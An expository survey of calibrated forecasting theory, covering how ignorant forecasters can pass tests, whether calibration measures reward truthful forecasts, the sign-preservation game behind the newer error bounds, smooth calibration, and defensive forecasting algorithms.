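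*Testable forecasts* (Pomatto, 2021) shows how simply an ignorant forecaster can deceive a test. Suppose a forecaster must assign a probability to each of the 1,024 possible weather records for the next ten days. The forecaster passes if they gave the record that occurs a higher probability than a benchmark did, and the benchmark gives every record 1/1,024. An ignorant forecaster can pick one record at random, give it probability zero and give each of the others 1/1,023. This forecaster fails only if the chosen record occurs, which has a 1 in 1,024 chance whatever the weather turns out to be.

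Removing the deadline does not help the employer. Shmaya proved that an ignorant forecaster can still pass essentially any test based on the forecasts made and the outcomes observed. Prior knowledge about the weather can help. If everyone agrees that each day's weather is a toss of the same biased coin, a forecaster has to state the bias at the start, and an ignorant one will usually get it wrong. Pomatto determines exactly which kinds of prior knowledge make a reliable test possible. Comparing forecasters can also help. Foster and Vohra's survey describes a test that identifies the informed one of two experts, provided that one of them is informed. If neither is, both can pass with false forecasts.

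### Tests that are hard to fool

Sandroni's theorem does not bound the time the ignorant forecaster needs to compute each forecast. *The Complexity of Forecast Testing* (Fortnow and Vohra, 2006) presents a fast test that an ignorant forecaster can pass only by solving a problem computer scientists believe is very hard.

The test reads the outcomes, a string of zeros and ones, as a whole number followed by a list of its supposed prime factors. If the list is wrong, the forecaster passes. If it is right, as with 8,051 followed by 97 and 83, the test computes the probability the forecasts gave this list once the number was known, and the forecaster fails if that probability was below $\varepsilon$. The test is quick because multiplying numbers and checking that they are prime are both easy.

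A true expert rarely fails the test. Only the appearance of the correct factors can cause a failure, and if the expert gives them a probability below $\varepsilon$, they appear with a probability below $\varepsilon$. An ignorant forecaster has to pass on every sequence, including those in which a number with hundreds of digits is followed by its factors. After seeing the number, it must therefore give the correct factors a probability of at least $\varepsilon$. Anyone could then factor such numbers in about $1/\varepsilon$ attempts by drawing digits at random according to the forecaster's probabilities. Many encryption systems rely on the belief that no efficient method for factoring large numbers exists.

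Fortnow and Vohra also built an even more demanding fast test. An ignorant forecaster who passes it could solve every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited time. They also proved that for any limit on the forecaster's computing time, there is a somewhat slower test that every forecaster within the limit eventually fails on one particular sequence. They construct this sequence by simulating the forecasters and repeatedly choosing an outcome that one of them considered no more than 50% likely.

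They conclude that Sandroni's theorem has little relevance for testing practical forecasting algorithms. This is fair about tests in general, since passing a well-chosen test can show that a forecaster either knows something or has enormous computing power. But their factoring test would pass almost anybody who forecasts ordinary weather, because ordinary weather doesn't encode the factors of large numbers. The calibration test remains easy to fool, because the interval algorithm needs only a few steps per forecast.

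### When telling the truth scores worse

Nearly all true experts pass a calibration test with a generous pass mark. But if an employer ranks forecasters by calibration error instead, an expert may do better by announcing something other than the true probabilities. *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues, 2024) calls a measure truthful if a forecaster who knows the probabilities minimizes expected error, at least approximately, by announcing them.

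The paper's main example uses blocks of three days. The first day of each block has a 50% chance of rain, the second is always dry and the third is always rainy, so a truthful forecaster says 50%, 0% and 100%. Over 300 days, the number of rainy days among the hundred with a 50% forecast will differ from 50 by about 4 on average, so the expected calibration error is about 4.

A strategic forecaster can reduce their calibration error to zero. If it rains on the first day, the forecaster says 50% again on the second day, which is sure to be dry. If the first day is dry, the forecaster waits and says 50% on the third day, which is sure to be rainy. Either way, each block has one rainy day and one dry day with a 50% forecast. The forecaster hides what they know about one day in three to offset the chance outcome of another. Their Brier score is about 0.167, twice the truthful forecaster's 0.083.

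Haghtalab and colleagues looked for the largest such gaps under the measures in use. The table lists totals over $T$ rounds, each for a situation chosen to expose that measure's weakness.

| Measure | Strategic forecaster | Truthful forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration error | 0 | at least of order $T$ |
| Smooth calibration error | 0 | at least of order $\sqrt T$ |
| Distance to calibration (the smallest total change that would make the forecasts perfectly calibrated) | 0 | at least of order $\sqrt T$ |
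| U-calibration error (the most that anyone with bounded payoffs loses by trusting the forecasts instead of one fixed forecast) | at most a constant | at least of order $\sqrt T$ |

The first gap is so large because ordinary calibration error treats 50% and 50.1% as unrelated forecasts. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (Hartline, Hu and Wu, 2025) gives an example in which each day's true probability is a random number between 1/3 and 2/3. The truthful forecaster never repeats a value, so each day adds the full difference between forecast and outcome, which is at least 1/3. A forecaster who says 50% every day has an average error of about $1/\sqrt T$ over $T$ days. A forecaster who always says slightly more than 50% is miscalibrated but still has a lower error than the truthful one.

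More forgiving measures reduce the problem but don't remove it. Haghtalab and colleagues show that for any independent events whose probabilities stay away from 0 and 1, a truthful forecaster's smooth calibration error is of order $\sqrt T$, while a strategic forecaster can keep it to a power of $\log T$. The Brier score is perfectly truthful, but it cannot serve as a calibration measure, because a forecaster who correctly says 50% for a fair coin scores 0.25 on every flip.

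To repair the measure, Haghtalab and colleagues propose including each round with probability one half, computing the smooth calibration error on the included rounds, and averaging over all possible selections. The strategic forecaster can no longer rely on a later day to cancel an earlier one, since a selection may include only one of them. In the 300-day example the advantage disappears, and both forecasters have an expected error of about 2.8. In general, a truthful forecaster's error under this measure is at most a constant factor times the lowest achievable error. A forecaster who knows nothing can still keep the error to $O(\sqrt T)$ against an adaptive adversary, without randomising.

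Exact truthfulness is possible if the forecaster must make all the forecasts before seeing any outcome. Hartline and colleagues split the forecasts at a random cut-off, square the total bias on each side, and average over all cut-offs. The expected square of each total equals the square of its expected value plus its variance. The two variances add up to the same amount wherever the split falls, so the forecasts affect only the squared expected values, which are zero when the forecasts are the true probabilities.

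If outcomes arrive one at a time, no measure that reliably separates calibrated from uncalibrated forecasts can be exactly truthful. Gokul, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction*, illustrate their proof with $n$ days on which a fair coin decides whether it rains, followed by $n$ days of certain rain. With probability $2^{-n}$, the first $n$ days are all dry. A truthful forecaster is then badly calibrated at 50%, and could become perfectly calibrated by saying 50% on all the rainy days too. Such histories are extremely rare, and Gokul and colleagues construct a measure under which the most a forecaster can gain by misreporting is a nearly exponentially small fraction of the error. They take the smooth calibration error, ignore the part that chance alone would explain, and add a small multiple of the Brier score.

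Truthfulness can also conflict with the guarantee for decision makers. *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures* (Qiao and Zhao, 2025) proves that if a measure gives correct forecasts of a fair coin a low error and always bounds the losses of people who trust the forecasts, it must sometimes heavily penalise forecasters for reporting the true probabilities. The conflict largely disappears if a little random noise affects each day's true probability, and the paper gives a measure for that case.

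### Calibration as a minimum requirement

Forecasts equal to the true probabilities are calibrated, apart from chance fluctuations, so a large calibration error over many rounds is evidence of a fault, even though a small one proves little. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, whom Foster and Vohra quote, studied the ten-year forecasts of political and economic pundits. Optimists gave a probability of 65% to rosy scenarios that came true 15% of the time, and pessimists gave 70% to bleak ones that came true 12% of the time. The optimists' Brier score is the sum of 0.25 for calibration and about 0.13 for refinement. The total, about 0.38, is worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by saying 50% every time.

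Calibration is also easy to check, since it involves only forecasts and outcomes. Hartline and colleagues' measure can be tested in time proportional to the number of forecasts. Miscalibration in past data is easy to correct by relabelling the bins. Foster and Hart call miscalibration one of the most embarrassing mistakes a statistician can make. People don't usually blame a forecaster for overlooking an obscure predictor, but if tripling the forecasts would have made them better, people will ask whether the forecaster ever looked at the results.

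Collina and colleagues therefore treat calibration as a minimum requirement. A doctor can ask for more, such as that the model also be calibrated among patients the doctor has already rated as high-risk. The hospital can check this from its own records too, because it involves only forecasts and outcomes.

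## The best possible rate and the computing time it takes

The interval algorithm keeps the calibration error below a constant times $T^{2/3}$ against any opponent. For more than two decades, nobody knew whether another forecaster could do better. The only known lower limit on the error came from coin flips. If a fair coin decides each day's weather, the best forecast is 50% every day, and the number of rainy days still differs from half of $T$ by an amount of order $\sqrt T$. Over a million days, the difference averages about 400, far below the 10,000 in Hart's bound.

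Researchers have since raised the lower bound and reduced the upper one, both by studying a board game that leaves out the probabilities and keeps only the direction of each error.

### Why simple adversaries fail

Suppose an adversary divides a million days into 100 epochs of 10,000 days and sets the chance of rain to 1% in the first epoch, 2% in the second, and so on up to 100%. If a forecaster always announces the true chance, the number of rainy days in an epoch differs from the number forecast by about 31 on average. Each epoch has its own forecast, so these errors cannot cancel across epochs, and they add up to about 3,100. With $T$ days and $T^{1/3}$ epochs, the total is of order $T^{2/3}$. To beat that rate, a forecaster must therefore sometimes announce something other than the true chance.

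Qiao and Valiant (2020), in *Stronger Calibration Lower Bounds via Sidestepping*, point out that such a forecaster easily beats this adversary. Forecasting 50.5% on all million days gives an expected error of only about 330, because the misses largely cancel when every day has the same forecast.

The adversary can respond by changing its plan partway. After 250,000 days, about 32,500 have been rainy, while the forecaster has predicted 126,250. If the adversary keeps every remaining day dry, this deficit of 93,750 cannot shrink. In general, the adversary can stop following its plan whenever the error is large and make the remaining days all wet or all dry, whichever preserves more of the error. At least half of the error then remains at the end. This threat, which Qiao and Valiant call early stopping, forces the forecaster to stay close to the true chance in most epochs.

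The forecaster can still cover up old errors. Suppose an epoch with a 50% chance of rain has more rainy days than its 50% forecasts predicted. If a later epoch has a 40% chance of rain, the forecaster can shrink this excess by saying 50% on some of those days, but if the later chance is 60%, saying 50% makes the excess grow. The adversary can therefore protect an excess by keeping all later chances higher, and a deficit by keeping them lower. Qiao and Valiant call this sidestepping.

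Each error the adversary protects halves the range of probabilities it can still use. If it protects every error, the range is narrower than a millionth after 20 epochs, and the forecaster can repeat a single forecast for the rest of the million days with almost no added error. The adversary therefore has to give up some errors to protect others, and the lower bound depends on how many it can protect.

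### The sign-preservation game

Qiao and Valiant turned this problem into a game on a row of $n$ empty cells. In each round one player, the pointer, chooses an empty cell or ends the game. If the pointer chooses a cell, the other player, the labeler, puts a plus or a minus in it, which removes every minus to its left and every plus to its right. The pointer tries to maximize the number of signs left at the end, and the labeler tries to minimize it.

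In the original game, the pointer can use each cell only once. Dagan and colleagues introduced a version with reuse, in which the pointer may return to a cell that has lost its sign. The labeler may also leave removable signs in place, though it has no reason to. Here is a short game with reuse on seven cells.

| Round | Cell chosen | Sign placed | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | Signs left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
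| 1 | 4 | + | | | | + | | | | 1 |
| 2 | 6 | − | | | | + | | − | | 2 |
| 3 | 5 | + | | | | + | + | − | | 3 |
| 4 | 7 | + | | | | + | + | | + | 3 |
| 5 | 6 | − | | | | + | + | − | | 3 |

In the first three rounds the pointer uses binary search, moving right after a plus and left after a minus, so no sign disappears. This strategy preserves every sign for $t$ rounds on a board of $2^t-1$ cells, whatever the labeler does. After round 3 no safe cell remains. The pointer chooses cell 7, which removes the minus in cell 6. Under the reuse rules it can then return to cell 6, but this removes the plus in cell 7. If the labeler had put a minus in cell 7, that minus would have survived the return to cell 6, and the board would have held four signs.

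The pointer corresponds to the adversary and the labeler to the forecaster. Each cell represents a chance of rain, with higher chances further to the right, and each round is an epoch with the chosen cell's chance of rain. A plus is an excess of rainy days at forecasts near that chance, and a minus is a deficit. A move to the left removes a plus because the forecaster can use a later epoch with a lower chance of rain to offset the excess. The signs left at the end are errors that the forecaster never had an opportunity to remove.

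### What surviving signs cost the forecaster

If the adversary plays $s$ rounds over $T$ days, each epoch lasts $T/s$ days, and random variation alone leaves an excess or deficit of order $\sqrt{T/s}$. If $m$ signs survive, the calibration error is about $m\sqrt{T/s}$. The adversary also needs a fairly small board, because with many cells the chances lie close together and a forecaster loses little by announcing a neighbouring cell's chance instead of the true one.

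Binary search saves too few signs for this purpose, because the number saved grows only like $\log n$. Qiao and Valiant save more by nesting boards. They start with a board of 255 cells, on which the pointer plays eight rounds and all eight signs survive. They then replace each cell with another board of 255 cells. The resulting board has 65,025 cells, and the pointer plays 64 rounds on it.

The pointer finishes a small game inside one large cell, notes the majority sign there, and chooses the next large cell on the side that is safe for that sign. Each of the first seven large cells keeps at least four of its eight signs, and the last keeps all eight, so at least $7\times4+8=36$ of the 64 signs survive, compared with 15 for a binary search on the same board. Each further level of nesting multiplies the guaranteed number by 4.5. Qiao and Valiant used this strategy to prove a lower bound of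 $\Omega(T^{0.528})$, the first above $\sqrt T$.

Their adversary watches the forecasts and adapts to them. Qiao and Valiant conjectured that random choices could replace this adaptation, and Dagan and colleagues proved it with a slightly better bound, $\Omega(T^{0.54389})$. In the smallest interesting case of their strategy, there are four cells and two rounds. The pointer tosses a coin to choose between cells 2 and 3, then another to choose between cells 1 and 4. The labeler must fill the first cell without knowing whether the next move will be to its left or its right, so whichever sign it chooses survives with probability one half. Larger boards use many such tosses. The pointer never looks at the signs, so the corresponding adversary can choose the weather for all $T$ days in advance. The bound therefore applies even when outcomes cannot depend on the forecasts.

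### Below $T^{2/3}$

Dagan and colleagues also showed that a good strategy for the labeler yields a good forecaster. Suppose for now that the forecaster knows each day's chance of rain. It first checks whether it can reduce an old error. For example, if there is an excess at 55% and today's chance is 48%, it forecasts 55%. If it can't reduce an error, it finds the cell that contains today's chance and looks up the labeler's sign. If the sign is plus, it forecasts slightly below the true chance, which builds up an excess. If the sign is minus, it forecasts slightly above.

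A forecaster who makes errors on purpose can choose the direction that later days are more likely to cancel. When few signs survive, the forecaster can reduce the error from chance by using fewer than $T^{1/3}$ different forecasts, without increasing the bias from rounding.

The rate then depends on how many signs the pointer can save in $n$ rounds on $n$ cells. If the pointer could always save a fixed fraction of $n$, no forecaster could improve on $T^{2/3}$ by more than logarithmic factors. Dagan and colleagues proved that the labeler can keep the number of saved signs to at most a constant times $n^{1-\delta}$ for some $\delta>0$.

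The labeler's strategy divides the board into halves, then divides each half again, down to single cells. A move into the right half removes every minus in the left half, and a move into the left half removes every plus in the right half. A pointer who keeps switching halves therefore loses many signs of both kinds. A pointer who finishes with the left half and then stays in the right half loses only the minuses on the left. From then on the labeler favours minuses over pluses in the right half, because the pluses on the left survived and the lost minuses need replacing.

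In every case the labeler does better by a constant factor than it would if the two halves did not affect each other. There are about $\log_2 n$ levels of halving, so these factors multiply to a power of $n$. The resulting calibration error is $O(T^{2/3-\delta/18})$, but Dagan and colleagues did not calculate $\delta$.

*Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond $T^{2/3}$* (Dai and Fishelson, 2026) gave the first explicit exponent. It replaced the labeler's four-phase procedure with a two-phase one whose parameters are easier to optimise by computer. After $t$ rounds on $n$ cells, the new procedure leaves at most a constant times $n^{0.00825}\,t^{0.95746}$ signs. When $t=n$, the exponents add up to about 0.9657, so $\delta$ is about 0.0343.

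With the earlier conversion from signs to forecasts, this would lower the exponent $2/3$ by only 0.0019. Dai and Fishelson also improved the conversion, using about $\log T$ simultaneous games instead of $(\log T)^2$. This nearly doubled the reduction to 0.0037, giving a bound of $O(T^{0.662942288})$. The best parameters in their numerical search would lower the exponent by another six billionths, so further progress probably needs a new strategy or analysis.

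### From an existence proof to a program

A computer can easily follow the labeler's strategy, but the forecaster also needs the day's chance of rain, which a real adversary does not reveal. Dagan and colleagues, and later Dai and Fishelson, get around this with Hart's minimax argument, so they prove that a suitable forecaster exists but do not give a practical way to compute its forecasts.

Zhang replaced the unknown chance with an estimate. Each day the program does the following.

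1. It lists candidate chances from 0 to 1 in steps of $1/\sqrt T$. For a million days there are 1,001 of them.
2. For each candidate, it runs a copy of Dagan and colleagues' forecaster to see what that forecaster would announce if the candidate were the true chance.
3. It looks up the residual for each of these announcements. The residual of a forecast is the number of rainy days on which the program has used it, minus the sum of the estimates on all days with that forecast.
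4. It chooses a random mixture of candidates for which the expected value of residual × (outcome − candidate) is at most slightly above zero, whether the day turns out wet or dry.
5. It draws one candidate from the mixture as the day's estimate $\tilde e_t$, passes it to the forecaster and announces the result.

A suitable mixture always exists. If the adversary revealed today's chance, the nearest candidate would be within $1/\sqrt T$ of it, and the expected product would be close to zero. The minimax theorem then guarantees a mixture that works even if the adversary doesn't reveal the chance. Hart uses the same theorem, but for a game that covers all $T$ days at once. Zhang applies it to a single day with two outcomes and about $\sqrt T$ candidates, a problem that a computer can solve directly.

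For each forecast $p$, the number of rainy days minus the number predicted splits into two parts:

$$\sum_{t:\,p_t=p}(y_t-p)=\sum_{t:\,p_t=p}(\tilde e_t-p)+\sum_{t:\,p_t=p}(y_t-\tilde e_t).$$

The first part measures how well the forecasts match the estimates. Dagan and colleagues' forecaster is guaranteed to control this bias for any sequence of inputs, even if the estimates are wrong. The second part is the residual. The mixture keeps the expected sum of squared residuals to order $T$, much as the interval algorithm does with its excesses and deficits. If the program uses $K$ different forecasts, the residuals add up to at most about $\sqrt{KT}$, which is small enough because $K$ is small. Zhang's bound has the same exponent as Dagan and colleagues', $2/3-\delta/18$, with an extra factor of $\log T$.

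Zhang's algorithm takes total time at most of order $T^{7/2}\log T$, which is polynomial, but for a million days $T^{7/2}$ is $10^{21}$ steps, or more than 30,000 years at a billion steps per second. The interval algorithm needs at most 100 million steps for the same number of forecasts, which would take about a tenth of a second at that speed. Zhang's algorithm spends most of its time copying the forecaster's entire stored history for every candidate on every day. Zhang wanted only to prove that polynomial time is possible and chose simple methods over fast ones, so a careful programmer could probably reduce the time considerably.

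Any better strategy for the labeler would also improve Zhang's error bound. Zhang's formula gives an exponent of about 0.6648 with Dai and Fishelson's value of $\delta$, slightly worse than the 0.6629 they prove without a program.

### What the improvement is worth

The table lists the bounds from lowest to highest. The last column gives their values for a million rounds, with all constants set to 1.

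| Bound on the calibration error | Source | Program | Value at $T=1{,}000{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least $T^{0.5}$ | Coin flips | | 1,000 |
| At least $T^{0.528}$ | Qiao and Valiant | | 1,470 |
| At least $T^{0.54389}$ | Dagan and colleagues | | 1,830 |
| At most $T^{0.66294}$ | Dai and Fishelson | None, existence only | 9,500 |
| At most $T^{2/3-c}$ for an unspecified $c>0$ | Dagan and colleagues | Zhang's, in polynomial time | Below 10,000 |
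| At most $T^{2/3}$ | Foster and Vohra | Interval algorithm, very fast | 10,000 |

On these figures, the improvement over Foster and Vohra's rate lowers the average calibration error from 0.0100 to 0.0095. It would take about $10^{81}$ rounds for the improved rate to give half the error of Foster and Vohra's.

Even the 5% gain at a million rounds depends on ignoring very large constants. Dai and Fishelson's proof uses a crude bound for games of up to ten billion rounds, which makes its constant larger than $10^{20}$. With that constant, the upper bound on the number of surviving signs in $n$ rounds on $n$ cells is lower than $n$ only when $n$ exceeds $10^{593}$. The true constant may be far smaller, but nobody has shown that the new forecasters beat the old one over any realistic number of rounds, so a hospital or a weather service should keep using the interval algorithm.

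The best upper bound is still about five times the best lower bound at a million rounds and about twelve times at a billion. With constants again set to 1, guaranteeing an average error of 1% takes a million daily forecasts at the classical rate and about 860,000 (more than 2,300 years) at Dai and Fishelson's rate. A method that matched the lower bound would need about 24,000 (66 years).

A better strategy for the pointer would raise the lower bound, and a better one for the labeler would reduce the upper bound. The exact exponent is still unknown, whereas for the smooth calibration error it is one half.

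## Error measures that ignore tiny differences between forecasts

Suppose half of 1,000 days are rainy and a forecaster says 50% every day. The calibration error is zero because the misses on rainy and dry days cancel. Now suppose the forecaster adds a different amount, always less than one millionth, to each forecast. Nobody using the forecasts would notice, but no forecast value occurs twice any more, so the misses cannot cancel. Each day adds about 0.5 to the calibration error, which rises from 0 to about 500. Over $T$ days it rises to about $T/2$, however small the added amounts are.

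A neural network's forecasts are long decimals, and nearly every patient gets a different one, so people who evaluate such models usually sort the forecasts into bins of equal width and treat each bin as a single value. *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2022) shows that the measured error can depend heavily on an arbitrary choice of how many bins to use. Suppose a model forecasts a chance of rain just below 50% on dry days and just above 50% on rainy days, and the two kinds of day are equally common. With ten bins, the two forecasts fall into different bins and the average error is almost one half. With eleven bins, they share the middle bin and the error is zero.

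### Smooth calibration error and distance to calibration

Kakade and Foster, in *Deterministic Calibration and Nash Equilibrium*, replaced the bins with tests whose weight changes gradually. A test $w$ gives each day's forecast $p_t$ a weight $w(p_t)$ between 0 and 1. Strict calibration allows a test with weight 1 at exactly 70% and weight 0 at 70.001%. Kakade and Foster allow only Lipschitz tests, whose weight changes by at most a fixed multiple of $\delta$ when the forecast changes by $\delta$. A forecaster is *weakly calibrated* if, for every such test, the average weighted bias $\frac1T\sum_t w(p_t)(y_t-p_t)$ goes to zero as $T$ grows.

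The *smooth calibration error* applies the same idea to a finite record:

$$\max_f\;\sum_{t=1}^T f(p_t)(y_t-p_t).$$

Here $f$ ranges over all tests whose weights lie between −1 and 1 and change by at most $\delta$ when the forecast changes by $\delta$. *Smooth Calibration, Leaky Forecasts, Finite Recall, and Nash Dynamics* (Foster and Hart, 2018) defines smooth calibration slightly differently, by averaging over nearby forecasts, and shows that this version is essentially equivalent to weak calibration.

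Błasiok and colleagues took a more direct approach. Their *distance to calibration* is the smallest total change to the forecasts that would make them perfectly calibrated:

$$\min_q\;\sum_{t=1}^T|p_t-q_t|,$$

where $q$ ranges over all forecast sequences that are perfectly calibrated for the same outcomes.

The table compares the measures on the opening example and on a record that Foster and Hart describe. In their record, a forecaster gives a 30.01% chance of rain on 200 days, 10 of them rainy, and a 29.99% chance on another 100 days, 80 of them rainy. It rains on 90 of the 300 days, which is exactly 30%.

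| Record | Calibration error | Smooth calibration error | Distance to calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% on each of 1,000 days, half of them rainy | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The same, with distinct amounts below one millionth added | about 500 | below 0.002 | below 0.001 |
| 30.01% on 200 days and 29.99% on 100 days | 100.03 | 0.02 | 0.03 |

Weak calibration concerns the long run, so a finite record cannot show whether a forecaster has it. If the opening example continued forever and the added amounts shrank towards zero, the forecaster would be weakly calibrated.

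### How the measures bound one another

The distance to calibration is never larger than the calibration error. If we replace each forecast with the frequency of rain on the days it was made, the new sequence is perfectly calibrated, and the total change equals the calibration error.

The smooth calibration error is at most twice the distance. Let $q$ be the nearest perfectly calibrated sequence. Every test totals zero on $q$, because the biases cancel at each forecast value. Moving one day's forecast from $q_t$ to $p_t$ changes its weight by at most $|p_t-q_t|$ and its error by exactly $|p_t-q_t|$, so that day's term changes by at most $2|p_t-q_t|$.

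A bound in the other direction needs an extra term. Błasiok and colleagues proved that the smooth calibration error is within a factor of two of a *lower distance*, which allows a single day to be split between several forecasts. Splitting can make the distance much smaller. Suppose a forecaster says 49% on two days and 51% on two others, and each pair has one dry day and one rainy day. Without splitting, the smallest change that calibrates the forecasts is to move all four to 50%, for a total change of 0.04. With splitting, 2% of a rainy day can move from 49% to 51%, and 2% of a dry day from 51% to 49%. Each forecast then matches its share of rain exactly, and the total change is only 0.0008.

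*On the Distance from Calibration in Sequential Prediction* (Qiao and Zheng, 2024) proves that over $T$ days splitting never lowers the calibration distance by more than a constant times $\sqrt T$. *Sharp Integrality Gaps in Calibration Distance* (Wang and Yang, 2026) improves that bound to $41\,T^{1/3}$, and to $m$ if the forecaster uses only $m$ different values. It also constructs records on which splitting lowers the distance by at least $T^{1/3}/1000$, so no bound of a smaller order is possible.

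Computing the distance takes longer than computing the calibration error. Qiao (2026), in *Computational and Statistical Hardness of Calibration Distance*, gives an exact algorithm that takes time of order $T^4$, or about $10^{12}$ steps for 1,000 days. It is fast enough for small records because at least one of the smallest changes that make the forecasts calibrated keeps the rainy days in order of their forecasts, and the dry days too, so the algorithm can skip most of the possible groupings. The problem becomes NP-hard if some cases count more than others or if each case has a probability instead of a definite outcome. The smooth calibration error is easier to compute because it is the solution of a linear program. Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Importance of Being Smoothly Calibrated*, describe it as essentially the best available approximation to the distance when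 only forecasts and outcomes are known. For people who prefer bins, Błasiok and colleagues recommend adding the bin width to the average error, which gives an upper bound on the average distance.

### What a decision maker can lose

Foster and Hart's record of 300 days is very close to calibrated by the new measures, but trusting it can lead to worse decisions than ignoring it. Suppose a traveller values a dry walk without an umbrella at 1, a wet one at 0 and any walk with an umbrella at 0.7. The traveller should then carry the umbrella when the chance of rain is above 30%. The traveller carries it on the 200 days with a 30.01% forecast, when it hardly ever rains, leaves it at home on the other 100 days, and gets wet on 80 of them. The average value is 0.53 a day, whereas carrying the umbrella every day would have given 0.7. The guarantee for people who trust calibrated forecasts therefore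 does not hold for these measures when a tiny change in the forecast can change the action.

Kakade and Foster solve this by having the user round the forecast at random. Rounded to whole percentages, 30.01% becomes 31% with probability 1% and 30% otherwise, and 29.99% becomes 29% with probability 1% and 30% otherwise. About 297 of the 300 days then have a forecast of 30%, and it rains on about 30% of those. In general, random rounding turns weakly calibrated forecasts into calibrated ones, up to the size of the rounding.

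### Forecasting without randomness

Under the strict measure, a forecaster who does not randomise cannot be calibrated against an adversary who makes it rain exactly when the forecast is below 50%. Foster and Hart point out that this is easy under the smooth measure. The forecaster says 50.01% on odd days and 49.99% on even days, so the weather alternates between dry and rainy. After 1,000 days the strict calibration error is about 500, but moving every forecast to 50%, with changes that add up to only 0.1, would make the forecasts perfectly calibrated. Foster and Hart prove that a deterministic forecaster can be smoothly calibrated against every adversary, including one who reads each forecast before choosing the weather. A weather service could therefore publish both its forecasts and its program and still be smoothly calibrated.

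Kakade and Foster's deterministic algorithm works like the interval algorithm without the coin toss. It keeps a record for each value on a grid and divides each day between the two grid values nearest to its forecast. Suppose the lower of two neighbours has had 3 rainy days too many and the upper has had 1 too few. The interval algorithm would choose the lower with probability 1/4 and the upper with probability 3/4. Their algorithm instead forecasts the point three quarters of the way from the lower to the upper. This fails under the strict measure, which scores that point separately from its neighbours. A gradual test gives the point nearly the same weight as its neighbours, so it can offset their errors.

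*Defensive Forecasting* (Vovk, Takemura and Shafer, 2005) presents a general version of this idea as a game between a forecaster and a gambler. Before each forecast, the gambler announces a stake $S_t(p)$ for every possible forecast $p$, and then wins $S_t(p_t)(y_t-p_t)$. A positive stake is a bet on rain and a negative one is a bet on a dry day. The stake must change continuously with $p$. The forecaster uses the following rule.

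1. If the stake is zero at some forecast, announce that forecast. The gambler then wins nothing.
2. If the stake is positive everywhere, announce 100%. A bet on rain cannot make money at that price.
3. If the stake is negative everywhere, announce 0%.

One of these cases always applies, because a continuous function cannot change sign without passing through zero. The gambler therefore never profits, whatever the weather. An adversary who switches from rain to dry weather at exactly 50% corresponds to a stake that jumps from positive to negative at that forecast, which the continuity condition rules out.

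To obtain calibration, the forecaster imagines a gambler who bets that past errors will continue:

$$S_t(p)=\sum_{s<t}K(p,p_s)(y_s-p_s).$$

The weight $K(p,p_s)$ is largest when the two forecasts are equal and falls smoothly as they move apart. If it has rained more often than forecast when forecasts were near $p$, the stake at $p$ is positive. The program searches for a forecast where the stake is zero. It tries the midpoint of the range, then continues in the upper half if the stake at the midpoint is positive and in the lower half otherwise. Vovk and colleagues used ten halvings. On 1,000 simulated coin flips, their forecasts were almost indistinguishable from the running share of ones. When 1,000 zeros followed, the forecasts fell fairly quickly.

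The dependence on nearby forecasts is essential. If the gambler tested only the total bias, the forecaster could say 50% on the first day and then predict the previous day's weather every day after that. As Vovk (2006) observes in *Defensive forecasting and competitive on-line prediction*, the predicted number of rainy days would never be off by more than one half.

Vovk also proved that, for a suitable $K$, the total bias under any gradual test is at most a constant times $\sqrt T$. For the tests in the smooth calibration error, Vovk's constants give a bound of less than $2\sqrt T$. As with the interval algorithm, a sum of squared biases grows by at most a constant per round, because the only other term in the increase is twice the gambler's winnings, which are never positive. The main drawback is computing time, since each trial forecast requires a sum over all earlier rounds. The simplest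 program adds up about $5\times10^{12}$ terms for a million forecasts.

### A forecaster almost one step ahead

Qiao and Zheng proved in 2024 that some forecaster can keep the expected distance to calibration to $O(\sqrt T)$. Their proof uses Hart's minimax argument, and finding the forecaster that way would require solving a game whose size is doubly exponential in $T$. They asked for an explicit and efficient algorithm. *An Elementary Predictor Obtaining $2\sqrt{T}+1$ Distance to Calibration* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) gives one that uses no randomness and takes only a few lines to write down.

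They begin with an imagined forecaster who commits to two neighbouring values, sees the day's weather, and then picks the value nearer to the outcome. The real forecaster cannot do this, but can work out afterwards which value the imagined one chose. For each possible forecast, which is a multiple of $1/m$, the program stores the imagined forecaster's bias: the number of rainy days predicted at that value minus the number observed. Each day the program does the following.

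1. Find two neighbouring values such that the bias is zero or negative at the lower one and zero or positive at the upper one.
2. Announce either of them.
3. After a dry day, add the day to the imagined record of the lower value. After a rainy day, add it to the record of the upper value.

Step 1 always succeeds, because the bias at 0% can never be positive and the bias at 100% can never be negative.

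Here is a run with $m=4$ against the adversary who makes it rain exactly when the announced forecast is below 50%. The forecaster uses the lowest suitable pair and announces its lower value.

| Day | Pair | Announced | Outcome | Imagined forecast | New bias at that value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 0.25 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 | −0.75 |
| 2 | 0.25, 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 3 | 0.5, 0.75 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
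| 4 | 0.25, 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 5 | 0.5, 0.75 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

From then on, days 4 and 5 repeat. The announced forecasts are badly calibrated in the strict sense, because it always rains after a forecast of 25% and never after a forecast of 50%. But the imagined forecaster says 50% every day from day 2, and in the long run it rains on half of those days.

As in Gupta and Ramdas's algorithm, each day's error works against any bias already there, so no imagined bias can leave the range from −1 to 1. There are $m+1$ possible forecasts, so the imagined forecaster's calibration error is at most $m+1$, and its distance to calibration is no larger. The announced forecast differs from the imagined one by at most $1/m$ a day, which adds at most $T/m$. Altogether,

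$$\text{distance to calibration}\;\le\;\frac Tm+m+1,$$

which equals $2\sqrt T+1$ when $m=\sqrt T$.

For a million rounds, the bound is 2,001, or 0.002 per round. The program stores 1,001 numbers and can use binary search to find a suitable pair in about ten checks. Gupta and Ramdas's forecaster had to announce both neighbours. The second announcement is unnecessary when error is measured by the distance to calibration, because a wrong choice adds only $1/m$. Collina and colleagues use this algorithm in the conversations they study, where a small distance to calibration is enough.

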